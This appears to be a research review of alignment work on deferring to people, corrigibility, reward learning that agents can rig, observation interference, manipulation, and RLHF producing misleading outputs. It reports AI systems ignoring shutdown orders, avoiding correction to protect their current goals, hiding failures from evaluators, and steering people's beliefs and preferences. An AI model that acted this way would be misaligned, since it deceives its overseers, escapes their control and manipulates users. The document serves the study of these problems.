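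A developer could also use the same videos to manipulate evaluators, for example by hiding the crashes to win approval for fast driving. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the examples represent how the system actually behaves. They recommend drawing examples from the current system without filtering out its failures.

This test is practical because an outsider could check a sample of videos against the full record. But it misses some things that can steer a judgement, such as wording. "Nine in ten patients have no side effects" and "one in ten patients has side effects" are equally accurate, yet may lead to different decisions. The risk is greater if the system chooses the wording and training rewards it for getting people to agree.

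Developers who follow the advice should check the trained system's performance as well as the evaluators' beliefs, because in the researchers' grid simulation a more accurate belief sometimes produced a worse agent.

### When is it worth asking?

The patient may still be mistaken after the system has explained what it can. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a system benefits from leaving the final decision to a person. In its model, a robot aims to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain about what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

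The system can add the drug without asking the patient, leave it out, or propose it and accept the patient's answer. Suppose the drug has a value of 10 for 80% of similar patients and −20 for the other 20%, who know from experience that they react badly to it. The system cannot tell which group this patient belongs to. Leaving the drug out has a value of 0, and adding it without asking has an average value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

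Patients who would react badly to the drug always refuse it. If everyone else accepts, proposing the drug is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. False beliefs reduce this value because some patients turn down a drug that would help them.

| Share of patients who would benefit but refuse by mistake | Propose and accept the answer | Add without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 4 |

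Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains if the action it is considering could turn out either good or bad. A system that is certain of the person's utility gains nothing by deferring, and it has a reason to defer only if the person never makes a mistake. For example, they say that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

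If the system's uncertainty about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action becomes more valuable to the person. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the system's best guess. If someone refuses every drug of this type, whether or not it would help them, the slope is zero and the system learns nothing from their refusal. Under the formula, acting without permission is then the better choice whenever μ is positive.

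This result gives developers a reason to inform people first. If an explanation reduces mistaken refusals from 60% to 10%, proposing the drug is worth 7.2 and the system no longer gains by acting without the patient's knowledge.

Developers cannot solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible, because such a system could not pick out a useful drug to propose. In the paper's simulations, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more options. The model also assumes that the system can learn about the person's utility only from their decision. If the system had another source of information, it might benefit from disabling the off switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself.

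The payoffs include only the effects of the drug. If being overruled would itself harm the patient, perhaps by making them distrust all their medicines, the designer has to subtract that harm from the value of acting without permission.

### When inference beats obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a person who gives a series of orders. A blindly obedient robot follows each one. Another robot uses the orders as evidence to estimate what the person wants, then takes whatever action seems best by that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one.

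The second robot provably does at least as well on average as one that obeys blindly, if it interprets the evidence correctly. Blind obedience is just as good only if the person always gives the best possible order. In simulations with ten options at each step, the robot gradually learned the person's goals and came to follow only the orders that served those goals. When people made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn what they wanted but eventually gained more from disobeying them.

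In the drug example, the result depends on how common mistaken refusals are. Out of 100 patients, 80 would benefit and 20 would react badly. If 60% of those who would benefit refuse by mistake, there are 48 mistaken refusals and 20 well-founded ones. Giving the drug to all 68 patients who refuse gains an average of 1.2 per patient, so inference does slightly better than obedience. But if only 20% refuse by mistake, there are 16 mistaken refusals and 20 well-founded ones, and overruling them loses an average of 6.7 per patient. A system that assumes 60% when the truth is 20% will therefore do far worse than one that obeys.

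Some errors in a robot's model of a person are harmless. If the robot estimates the person's goals only from how well those goals explain the person's orders, misjudging how error-prone the person is doesn't change how it ranks the options. For example, assuming that the person is twice as error-prone just doubles the robot's estimate of how much the person cares about everything. This no longer holds if the robot also uses prior assumptions about people's goals. The result applies only to random mistakes, not to false beliefs.

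Leaving out something the person cares about is a more serious flaw in the model. Suppose the medical system considers only pain relief and stomach upset, and both are proportional to the dose. Whatever weight the patient gives to each, either the full dose or no drug will be best. The patient asks for half a dose because a full one would make them too drowsy to drive. No goal in the model can explain this request, so the system treats it as a mistake and overrules it.

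In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Designers should therefore include too many features that might matter rather than too few.

A robot can also test its model of the person before it starts to disobey. For example, it can obey the first ten orders and check whether the goals it would infer from each order alone would lead it to the same action. If they often would not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this test improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise. Even so, Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience until models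 of people improve.

This advice matters particularly for belief modelling. A learner that doesn't account for false beliefs will take repeated refusals as a sign that the patient dislikes the drug, and will usually obey. A learner that models beliefs can instead attribute the refusals to a misunderstanding. This helps if the patient is mistaken, but it also lets the learner dismiss good reasons that its model does not include.

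### When the system itself is faulty

In the work on off switches and obedience, a system defers because it treats the person's decision as information about their goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether this is desirable or a flaw. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such a system may stop deferring when its program contains an error, which is when people most need to stop it.

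He illustrates this with a game in which an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. Only the person knows which value is right. In 10% of cases, a programmer has mixed up a plus and a minus sign, so the system calculates the two possible values as 2 and 54. Both are higher than 1, so it takes the action and ignores any instruction to shut down.

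The faulty system is still uncertain about what the person wants, but going ahead is best under every possibility it considers, so an instruction to stop cannot change its decision. In 5% of cases the program is faulty and the action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person's expected value is negative whatever orders they give.

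Similarly, a medical program that counted the severity of side effects as a benefit would rate a drug more highly when the patient complained about it.

If the designer forces the system to obey every shutdown instruction, the person can expect to gain 0.9. They order the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one. But the system may find a way to avoid receiving the instruction. Carey considers two remedies:

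- The designer could reward the system heavily for shutting down, but it would then shut down even when it was working properly.
- The designer could make a shutdown worth as much to the system as continuing. This works if avoiding the instruction has a small cost, but fails if it brings a small benefit.

Carey also shows that the ten-order test can miss an error. Suppose the medical program records two drugs with similar names as one. It passes the test because it correctly predicts that the patient will take "the drug" every day, but it may then start to dispense the wrong one.

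He does not dispute the theorems for systems without such errors, and he accepts that some part of any system has to work. He would like that part to be a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, so safety does not depend on a correct model of everything a person might want. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or bypass the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

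Later proposals also treat stopping separately from the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a system several objectives in strict order, so it considers the task only after satisfying the safety objectives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

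Under a comparable rule, the medical system would never dispense a drug that the patient has refused, whatever it infers about their goals. Some patients would then go without a drug that would help them, but the system could still make this less common by explaining the facts.

### Would the patient's informed self have authority?

The calculations so far assume that the patient's real goal, even while refusing the drug, is to be free of pain without becoming addicted. Philosophers disagree about whether the desires a person would have if fully informed determine what is good for them now.

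In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) defends the idea with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who reasons perfectly and knows everything about himself and his situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though he wants milk.

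The informed self says what it would want the actual person to want, rather than what it wants for itself, because their needs differ. For example, Lonnie would benefit from a good deal more information, while Lonnie-Plus needs none. Lonnie-Plus also takes into account how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids. Likewise, an informed version of the patient would know both that the drug is not addictive and how frightened the patient would be to find it in their pill box.

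Railton argues that this account explains why some people do better than others by following their desires. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, and he recovers but Lonnie does not. The account also fits the way people usually treat learning that they would not want something if they knew more, which is as a reason not to pursue it.

Connie Rosati criticised such accounts in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) describes two objections. One is that what is good for a person must connect with what they care about, and a fully informed self may care about different things. For instance, the informed self would need empathy to understand how a person's blunt criticism hurts their friends. A person without empathy might not be moved by its advice, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason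 to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it.

Rosati also objects that a fully informed self may be impossible. To compare a life of close attention to other people with a life of indifference to them, that self would have to appreciate each life as the person living it would. Each life requires a different personality, and a self that could take on either might have no personality of its own to guide its choice.

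Defenders have several replies. Norlin points out that Rosati does not prove such a self is impossible, and that her objections apply only to accounts that require complete information. An account based on everything the person is capable of knowing might survive them. Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's premise that something can be good for a person only if they can care about it, and argues that all five of her arguments for it fail. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to the related objection that full-information accounts tie people to their current motives and leave no room for ideals about what kind of person to become. He counts those ideals among the person's motives.

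Rosati's objections are strongest when new information would change the person deeply. The patient needs to learn only one fact, and can understand it without becoming someone else. *On the limits of idealized values* questions whether an idealised self can provide an authoritative standard of value, but accepts that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value. If the patient wants pain relief and would take a non-addictive drug, supporters and critics of idealisation can agree that the refusal rests on such a mistake.

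Railton's account concerns what is good for a person, not what others may do to them, so it does not follow that the system may give the patient the drug. Someone can accept that clear fluids are good for Lonnie and still think it would be wrong to slip them into his glass. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that what the informed self can reasonably want for the actual person depends on what it could reliably convey to that person. On that view, explaining the facts to the patient is part of finding out what they should want.

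### When a refusal mixes beliefs and values

Suppose the patient says, "I don't want to depend on a pill." They may expect to become addicted, or they may value coping without help. The system could ask whether they would take the drug if it were not addictive. If they say yes, they are refusing because they believe it is addictive, and the system can show them the evidence. If they say no, correcting that belief would not remove their reason for refusing.

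Many patients will not be sure, and the conversation may influence their answer. Railton acknowledges that giving people information can change the interests one is trying to measure, and that even asking them to reflect on a preference can change it. For example, a long discussion of addiction might give the patient a fear they did not have before.

Railton also considers whether there is a definite answer to what a fully informed person would want. People can often predict how one new fact would change someone's desires, so adding facts one at a time might eventually show what that person would want if fully informed. He concedes that this works only if the order of the facts makes no lasting difference, which he calls "a big 'if'".

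To test whether a system can predict what an informed patient would choose, researchers could give similar groups of patients the same facts about a drug in different orders. If the groups reach similar decisions, the system has some basis for its prediction. If their decisions depend on the order, the prediction depends on how the system presents the facts, and the system should not use it to overrule a refusal.

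## When does a learning agent gain by changing what people believe?

A system that explains facts to patients also influences their answers, and training can reward that influence. Suppose developers score the medical system by how satisfied patients say they are after a month. The system can raise its score by choosing better drugs or by persuading patients that a poor treatment is working. Training rewards a high rating equally in both cases, so it favours whichever method produces one more easily.

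A learning agent can gain by changing what people believe when its score depends on judgements they make after it has acted, and its actions can change those judgements. If a patient wrote down their wishes before meeting the agent and the developers scored it only against that note, changing the patient's mind would not raise its score.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. The system may never act on the incentive, because it has too little data or capacity, or because training settles on another strategy. The ability to influence people can also exist without an incentive. The driving videos that Dandekar and colleagues showed participants shifted their preferences, but no system had learned to pick those videos to raise its reward.

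Carroll and colleagues use the word "intention" only for systems that we can understand as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves an objective. A system can learn to manipulate people by trial and error without any such planning. A language model can also pick up manipulative phrasing from novels and internet text, even if its training never rewards it for influencing anyone.

### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

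*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In the running example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child who adopts the banker's goal earns a reward of 10, while one who adopts the doctor's goal earns 1.

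Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child asks the mother, because that leads to 10 instead of 1. No learning takes place, since the child knew both answers in advance and picked a goal by picking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if the average goal that the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy π:

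Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, summed over all histories h and reward functions R

A history h is the full record of the agent's actions and observations. P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process assigns to the reward function R after history h.

If the parents agree but the child does not know what they agree on, either parent will reveal the same answer. This process is uninfluenceable, which means that the environment alone settles the goal and the agent's history only provides evidence about the environment:

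P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments μ

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. Its goal is to win with that colour, but before the toss it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each goal has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains from swapping because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

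Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever goal the child ends up with.

| | Worth by the banker's goal | Worth by the doctor's goal | Goal the child adopts | What the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher on both goals, but the child asks the mother because it compares a score of 9 on one goal with a score of 1 on the other. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this. They also prove that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the goals. Relabelling keeps the structure of the process and changes only which reward functions the answers stand for. A riggable process may therefore avoid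 these sacrifices with one set of goals, but its structure doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them with another.

### Pointless questions and avoided answers

The researchers also trained simulated agents on a 4-by-3 grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Collecting the money earns 10 under the banker's goal, collecting the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's goal, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. The table compares an agent that adopts the answer of the first parent it meets with one that has an uninfluenceable learning process.

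| What the agent knows about the answers | What the influenceable agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the uninfluenceable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely to be either | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

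In the first case, the agent takes a detour to hear an answer it can already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it gives each goal half the weight until it asks, so it expects 4.9 from the money and has good reason not to ask. A medical system with this flaw might avoid asking a patient about side effects if the answer would make it pursue a harder goal.

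The uninfluenceable agent pursues the goal that the mother would have named if the agent had asked her directly. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever goal someone writes in an envelope within the next hour can write its own goal there. If the agent is instead told to maximise the goal that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own message is not evidence of what that person would have written.

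This remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", because a learning process is almost certainly riggable, Armstrong and colleagues warn, if people can modify it while it runs. Developers of RLHF, however, have reason to want human input to continue during training. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, continuing feedback kept the Pong agent from learning endless rallies.

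### Treating feedback as evidence

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find which parts of the world an agent could gain by changing. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

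In a causal diagram of an agent that maximises a reward function fitted to people's feedback, a path runs from the agent's action to the feedback, then to the reward function, and then to the reward. The agent may therefore gain by influencing the feedback. A diagram can rule out such an incentive but can't establish that it exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

Everitt and colleagues then redraw the diagram for an agent that uses feedback as evidence about a fixed goal. The rewards now depend on what the person really wants, which no action can change. Feedback affects the rewards only by helping the agent choose its later actions. It follows that the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about the goal, under three assumptions:

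- The feedback has no direct effect on the world.
- The feedback reveals nothing about how the world works, only about the goal.
- The rewards do not depend on the feedback.

In one example, an agent should move diamonds to a goal area, but its program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the program, while stepping on certain tiles flips the setting for rocks or the setting for diamonds. An ordinary agent sets both to positive and collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence, and knows that the correction is trustworthy, visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

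The first assumption often fails in conversations. A patient who says "yes" to a drug will probably go on to take it, so a system that has already concluded the drug is good for the patient gains from a "yes" even if it learns nothing new about the patient's goals.

Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent seeking information might get it by unacceptable means, such as forceful interrogation. They add that the designer has to specify how probable each piece of feedback would be under each possible goal, and that the usual choice, noisy rationality, does not describe feedback the agent has tampered with.

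Another design avoids this dependence by having the agent judge its plans with its current reward function. If the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it protects its current goal, so in the example it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always pursue its current goal, it has no reason to avoid or seek a correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this indifference with learning from evidence, so that developers can replace the learning process if its assumptions prove wrong.

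### When the belief model is wrong

A made-up example shows how far a belief model can remove a learning system's incentive to change what people believe. Half of all patients want a certain drug. When the system describes the drug honestly, 90% of those who want it say "yes", and so do 10% of those who don't. When the system gives a misleading sales pitch, 90% of both groups say "yes".

After an honest description, the system should put the probability that the patient wants the drug at 90% if they say "yes" and 10% if they say "no". After the pitch, the probability should stay at 50%, because patients who want the drug and patients who don't give the same answers. The table shows the average estimate that each of three systems predicts it will reach.

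| System | Expects after an honest description | Expects after the pitch | Really reaches after the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the pitch does, and allows for it when interpreting answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows what the pitch does, but interprets answers as if the description were honest | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Does not know what the pitch does | 50% | 50% | 82% |

The 82% comes from 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. If its reward is higher when it believes that patients want what it dispenses, the system in the middle row expects to gain from giving the pitch. Its learning process is riggable because it can predict an effect of the pitch that it ignores when it interprets feedback. The system in the last row has no reason to plan a pitch, but it may learn to give one by trial and error if training reinforces whatever raises its estimate of satisfaction.

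So an error in the belief model does not always restore the incentive. If patients are more agreeable than the model assumes, but equally so whatever the system does, the estimates will be wrong but no action will make them more favourable. Errors are dangerous when they vary with the system's behaviour, because the system can then gain by choosing the behaviour for which the error is most in its favour. Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows the whole belief model, which puts their theory in the table's first row. A real model would have gaps, and training a system to score highly under that model can favour behaviour that exploits them.

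An accurate belief model creates a different risk, because an agent can also use it to predict which false impressions would be rewarded. In the earlier CUDA example, hiding a failed installation increases the agent's reward unless the evaluator is very suspicious. An agent without a model of the evaluator has to discover this through many attempts, but one that can estimate the evaluator's suspicion can work out in advance when to hide an error. Similarly, a learner can use the 90% figure to recognise the robot hand's false grasp, but a robot could use the same figure to compare camera angles and choose the most misleading one.

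The system's incentive to change a person's beliefs depends on whether it uses its model of those beliefs to estimate the person's real goals or to maximise their approval. Keeping that model away from the part of the system that chooses actions would give only limited protection, because language models can persuade people without planning around their beliefs, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues.

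### Why a perfectly aligned assistant might hide information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant may mislead a person even when it has exactly that person's goals. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. In the partially observable version, each may see only part of the situation.

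An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling information.

The best assistant often reveals its failures. Suppose it installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half of the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or skip it and earn 0. Without a log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so the person skips it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only if the installation worked, and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, while standard RLHF can lead an agent to suppress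 errors.

Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for an ideal assistant to interfere anyway.

An assistant can remove information from what a person sees in order to pass on what it knows. For example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. If it can't send messages, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person can then choose well even if they assume the list is complete. If communication took no effort and was always clear, the assistant would never need to do this, but messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

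A learning agent can gain by changing what a person believes if doing so reveals what the person wants. In the paper's example, a person has to choose between two computers that are both built around ordinary processors (CPUs). The assistant makes one look as if it were built around graphics processors (GPUs), so the person's choice reveals which kind they prefer. Later the assistant has to choose between the two kinds for them. The first choice is worth up to 1 and the later one up to 10. If all the preferences are equally likely, the trick loses an average of 0.5 on the first choice and gains an average of 5 on the later one.

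This example makes the causal diagrams less reassuring, because an agent whose only objective is to make feedback more informative can still have a reason to deceive the person who gives it. That reason disappears if the two can tell each other everything relevant without spending any time or effort.

**Making the choice easier.** A person must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting. If the person makes noisily rational choices with β = 1, they get an average value of 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When the manual shows a difference of only 1, they pick the wrong setting 27% of the time. With the summary, they always expect a difference of 4 and pick the wrong setting less than 2% of the time. For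 a person with a low enough β, the manual is at least as good. The result depends heavily on the choice formula, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it on people.

In one simulation, an assistant could hide some of five products from a shopper. Each product's value had one part that only the shopper could see and another that the assistant could see for some products. An assistant with no information of its own did best by hiding nothing, and the more information it had, the more it gained from hiding products. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which left the shopper only one to pick.

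Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. In practice, users rarely know the policy, and they may be unable to tell whether a list was shortened to help them or to sell them something. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could notify users when they hide something and let users override it.

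### When the goal itself can change

The arguments so far treat the person's goal as fixed and only their beliefs as open to influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model adds a cognitive state, θ, to the usual description of an environment. It includes anything in the person that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and the person:

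T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward for a step, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on the cognitive state θ of the person judging it, so the same person can judge the same step good in one state and bad in another.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes being shown them and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one +100. After three steps, the system's total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur therefore converts him, although he would have objected at the start.

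Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an assistant encourages him to pursue it, he will hate life as a poet.

The researchers compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead of a single fixed reward.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Rewards turning Bob into someone easier to please |
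| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores objections from earlier versions, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in early views, or make the poet permanently unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on natural change, and can still push the poet into his unhappy career |
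| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided that the system does not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the current step only | Makes systems less capable, and still permits quick forms of influence |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to decide which version is correct |
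| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for language models most resembles the final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

All these drawbacks appear in examples where the designer knows exactly how the person would judge everything and how each action would change that person, so better measurement would not remove the drawbacks. The examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. Even so, no objective in the table both permits useful influence and excludes harmful influence unless someone decides which is which.

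### Planning less far ahead, or penalising change

Having a system plan less far ahead is an attractive remedy because some kinds of influence take time. A system that plans only one step ahead cannot learn a ten-step campaign of persuasion. It also gains nothing by giving up reward now to make a person more compliant later.

Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that maximises real-time reward will change a person if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best available without it. The proof covers a simple class of cases, where the person can change only once and cannot change back. For example, if changing someone means giving up 100 units of reward but raises the average from 5 to 6 per step, the gain makes up for the loss after about 100 steps.

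A system that plans only one step ahead has a reason to use clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of users' trust in its recommendations. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer plans. A short planning horizon may also fail to prevent slow forms of influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that when a company repeatedly retrains and adjusts a system, keeping whatever increases profits, it may select for such influence even if no single round of training rewarded it.

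Designers can also penalise the system for changing people. If the penalty covers any change from how a person started, it discourages a news service from informing its readers. Comparing the person with how they would have changed without the system is fairer, but somebody has to decide what "without the system" means. For a recommender, it could mean random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform at all. And if people would have become more polarised without the system, this penalty would discourage it from preventing that.

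### A changed belief and a changed preference

A patient who learns that a drug is not addictive may start to want it, but their goal of relief without addiction has not changed. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call this a change in the patient's reward function. Current learning methods would still record it as one, because they do not separate beliefs from other influences on a judgement.

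If a learner could separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, designers could score each outcome by how the person would judge it if they had true beliefs. An agent would then gain nothing by telling a patient a comforting lie. This is the main way belief modelling can help with the problem, and it requires the model to be right about both the patient's beliefs and the facts.

Correct facts do not settle the matter when a preference changes. Months of conversation with the system might lead the patient to care more about comfort and less about being alert enough to drive. The earlier patient and the later one could agree on every fact and still disagree about the drug. Many cases mix changes in belief with changes in preference. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later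 satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead, and she becomes content with a poor diet. She may now believe that the food does less harm, or she may care less about the harm.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people usually have a settled preference to protect. They cite research showing that people form preferences partly through being asked about them, and conclude that alignment should govern how AI systems influence the preferences people develop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from single users to whole populations. If Kanwal and Tran are right, even an agent that asks questions only to learn a person's goal will sometimes change that goal by asking. The causal diagrams assume that it cannot.

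### Honest teaching and manipulation

Nearly every useful system influences people, so designers need a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* compares existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they draw on four elements: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm.

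Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. The paper argues that people are persuaded when they know someone is influencing them and meaningfully agree to it, coerced when they know but do not agree, and manipulated when they are unaware of the influence. Deception, in which the deceiver means to create a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but people can also manipulate others with true statements. For example, someone could keep a friend off a flight by mentioning real, recent plane crashes.

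By this standard, the medical system teaches the patient if it presents the evidence on addiction openly and the patient knows that it is trying to change their mind. It manipulates them if it selects, without saying so, the facts most likely to produce a "yes", even if every fact is true. Some researchers would rather count all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids judging what is harmful. But under that rule, a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more would be manipulative, even though it is meant to influence the students and they may have asked for it.

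Covertness is hard to measure. People may not notice that a system has changed them, and asking them about it may prompt them to say that it has. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests asking people in advance what influence they want, such as how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Their approval afterwards is weak evidence on its own, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would also approve of how he changed. The earlier answer is free of the system's influence only if developers ask before the person starts using it.

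## Do systems trained on feedback mislead people or change their beliefs?

A system may have an incentive to mislead people and never act on it, so researchers have to compare its behaviour before and after training on feedback to find out whether the training makes it more misleading. A system could mislead evaluators about its own work, as the robot hand did, or change what people believe about the world. Researchers usually train a system when they study whether it misleads evaluators, but experiments on people's beliefs usually use a finished chatbot that has been told to persuade them.

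### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short Python programs.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two simplest available tests. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

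Real people then judged the results without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
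|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right. When they argued for wrong answers, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the student evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training, so carelessness does not explain their extra errors.

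A later replication casts doubt on what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could score an argument only by how plausible it sounded. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

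They then reran one of the three experiments, the one with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not rerun the human study or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the prompts were cut short.

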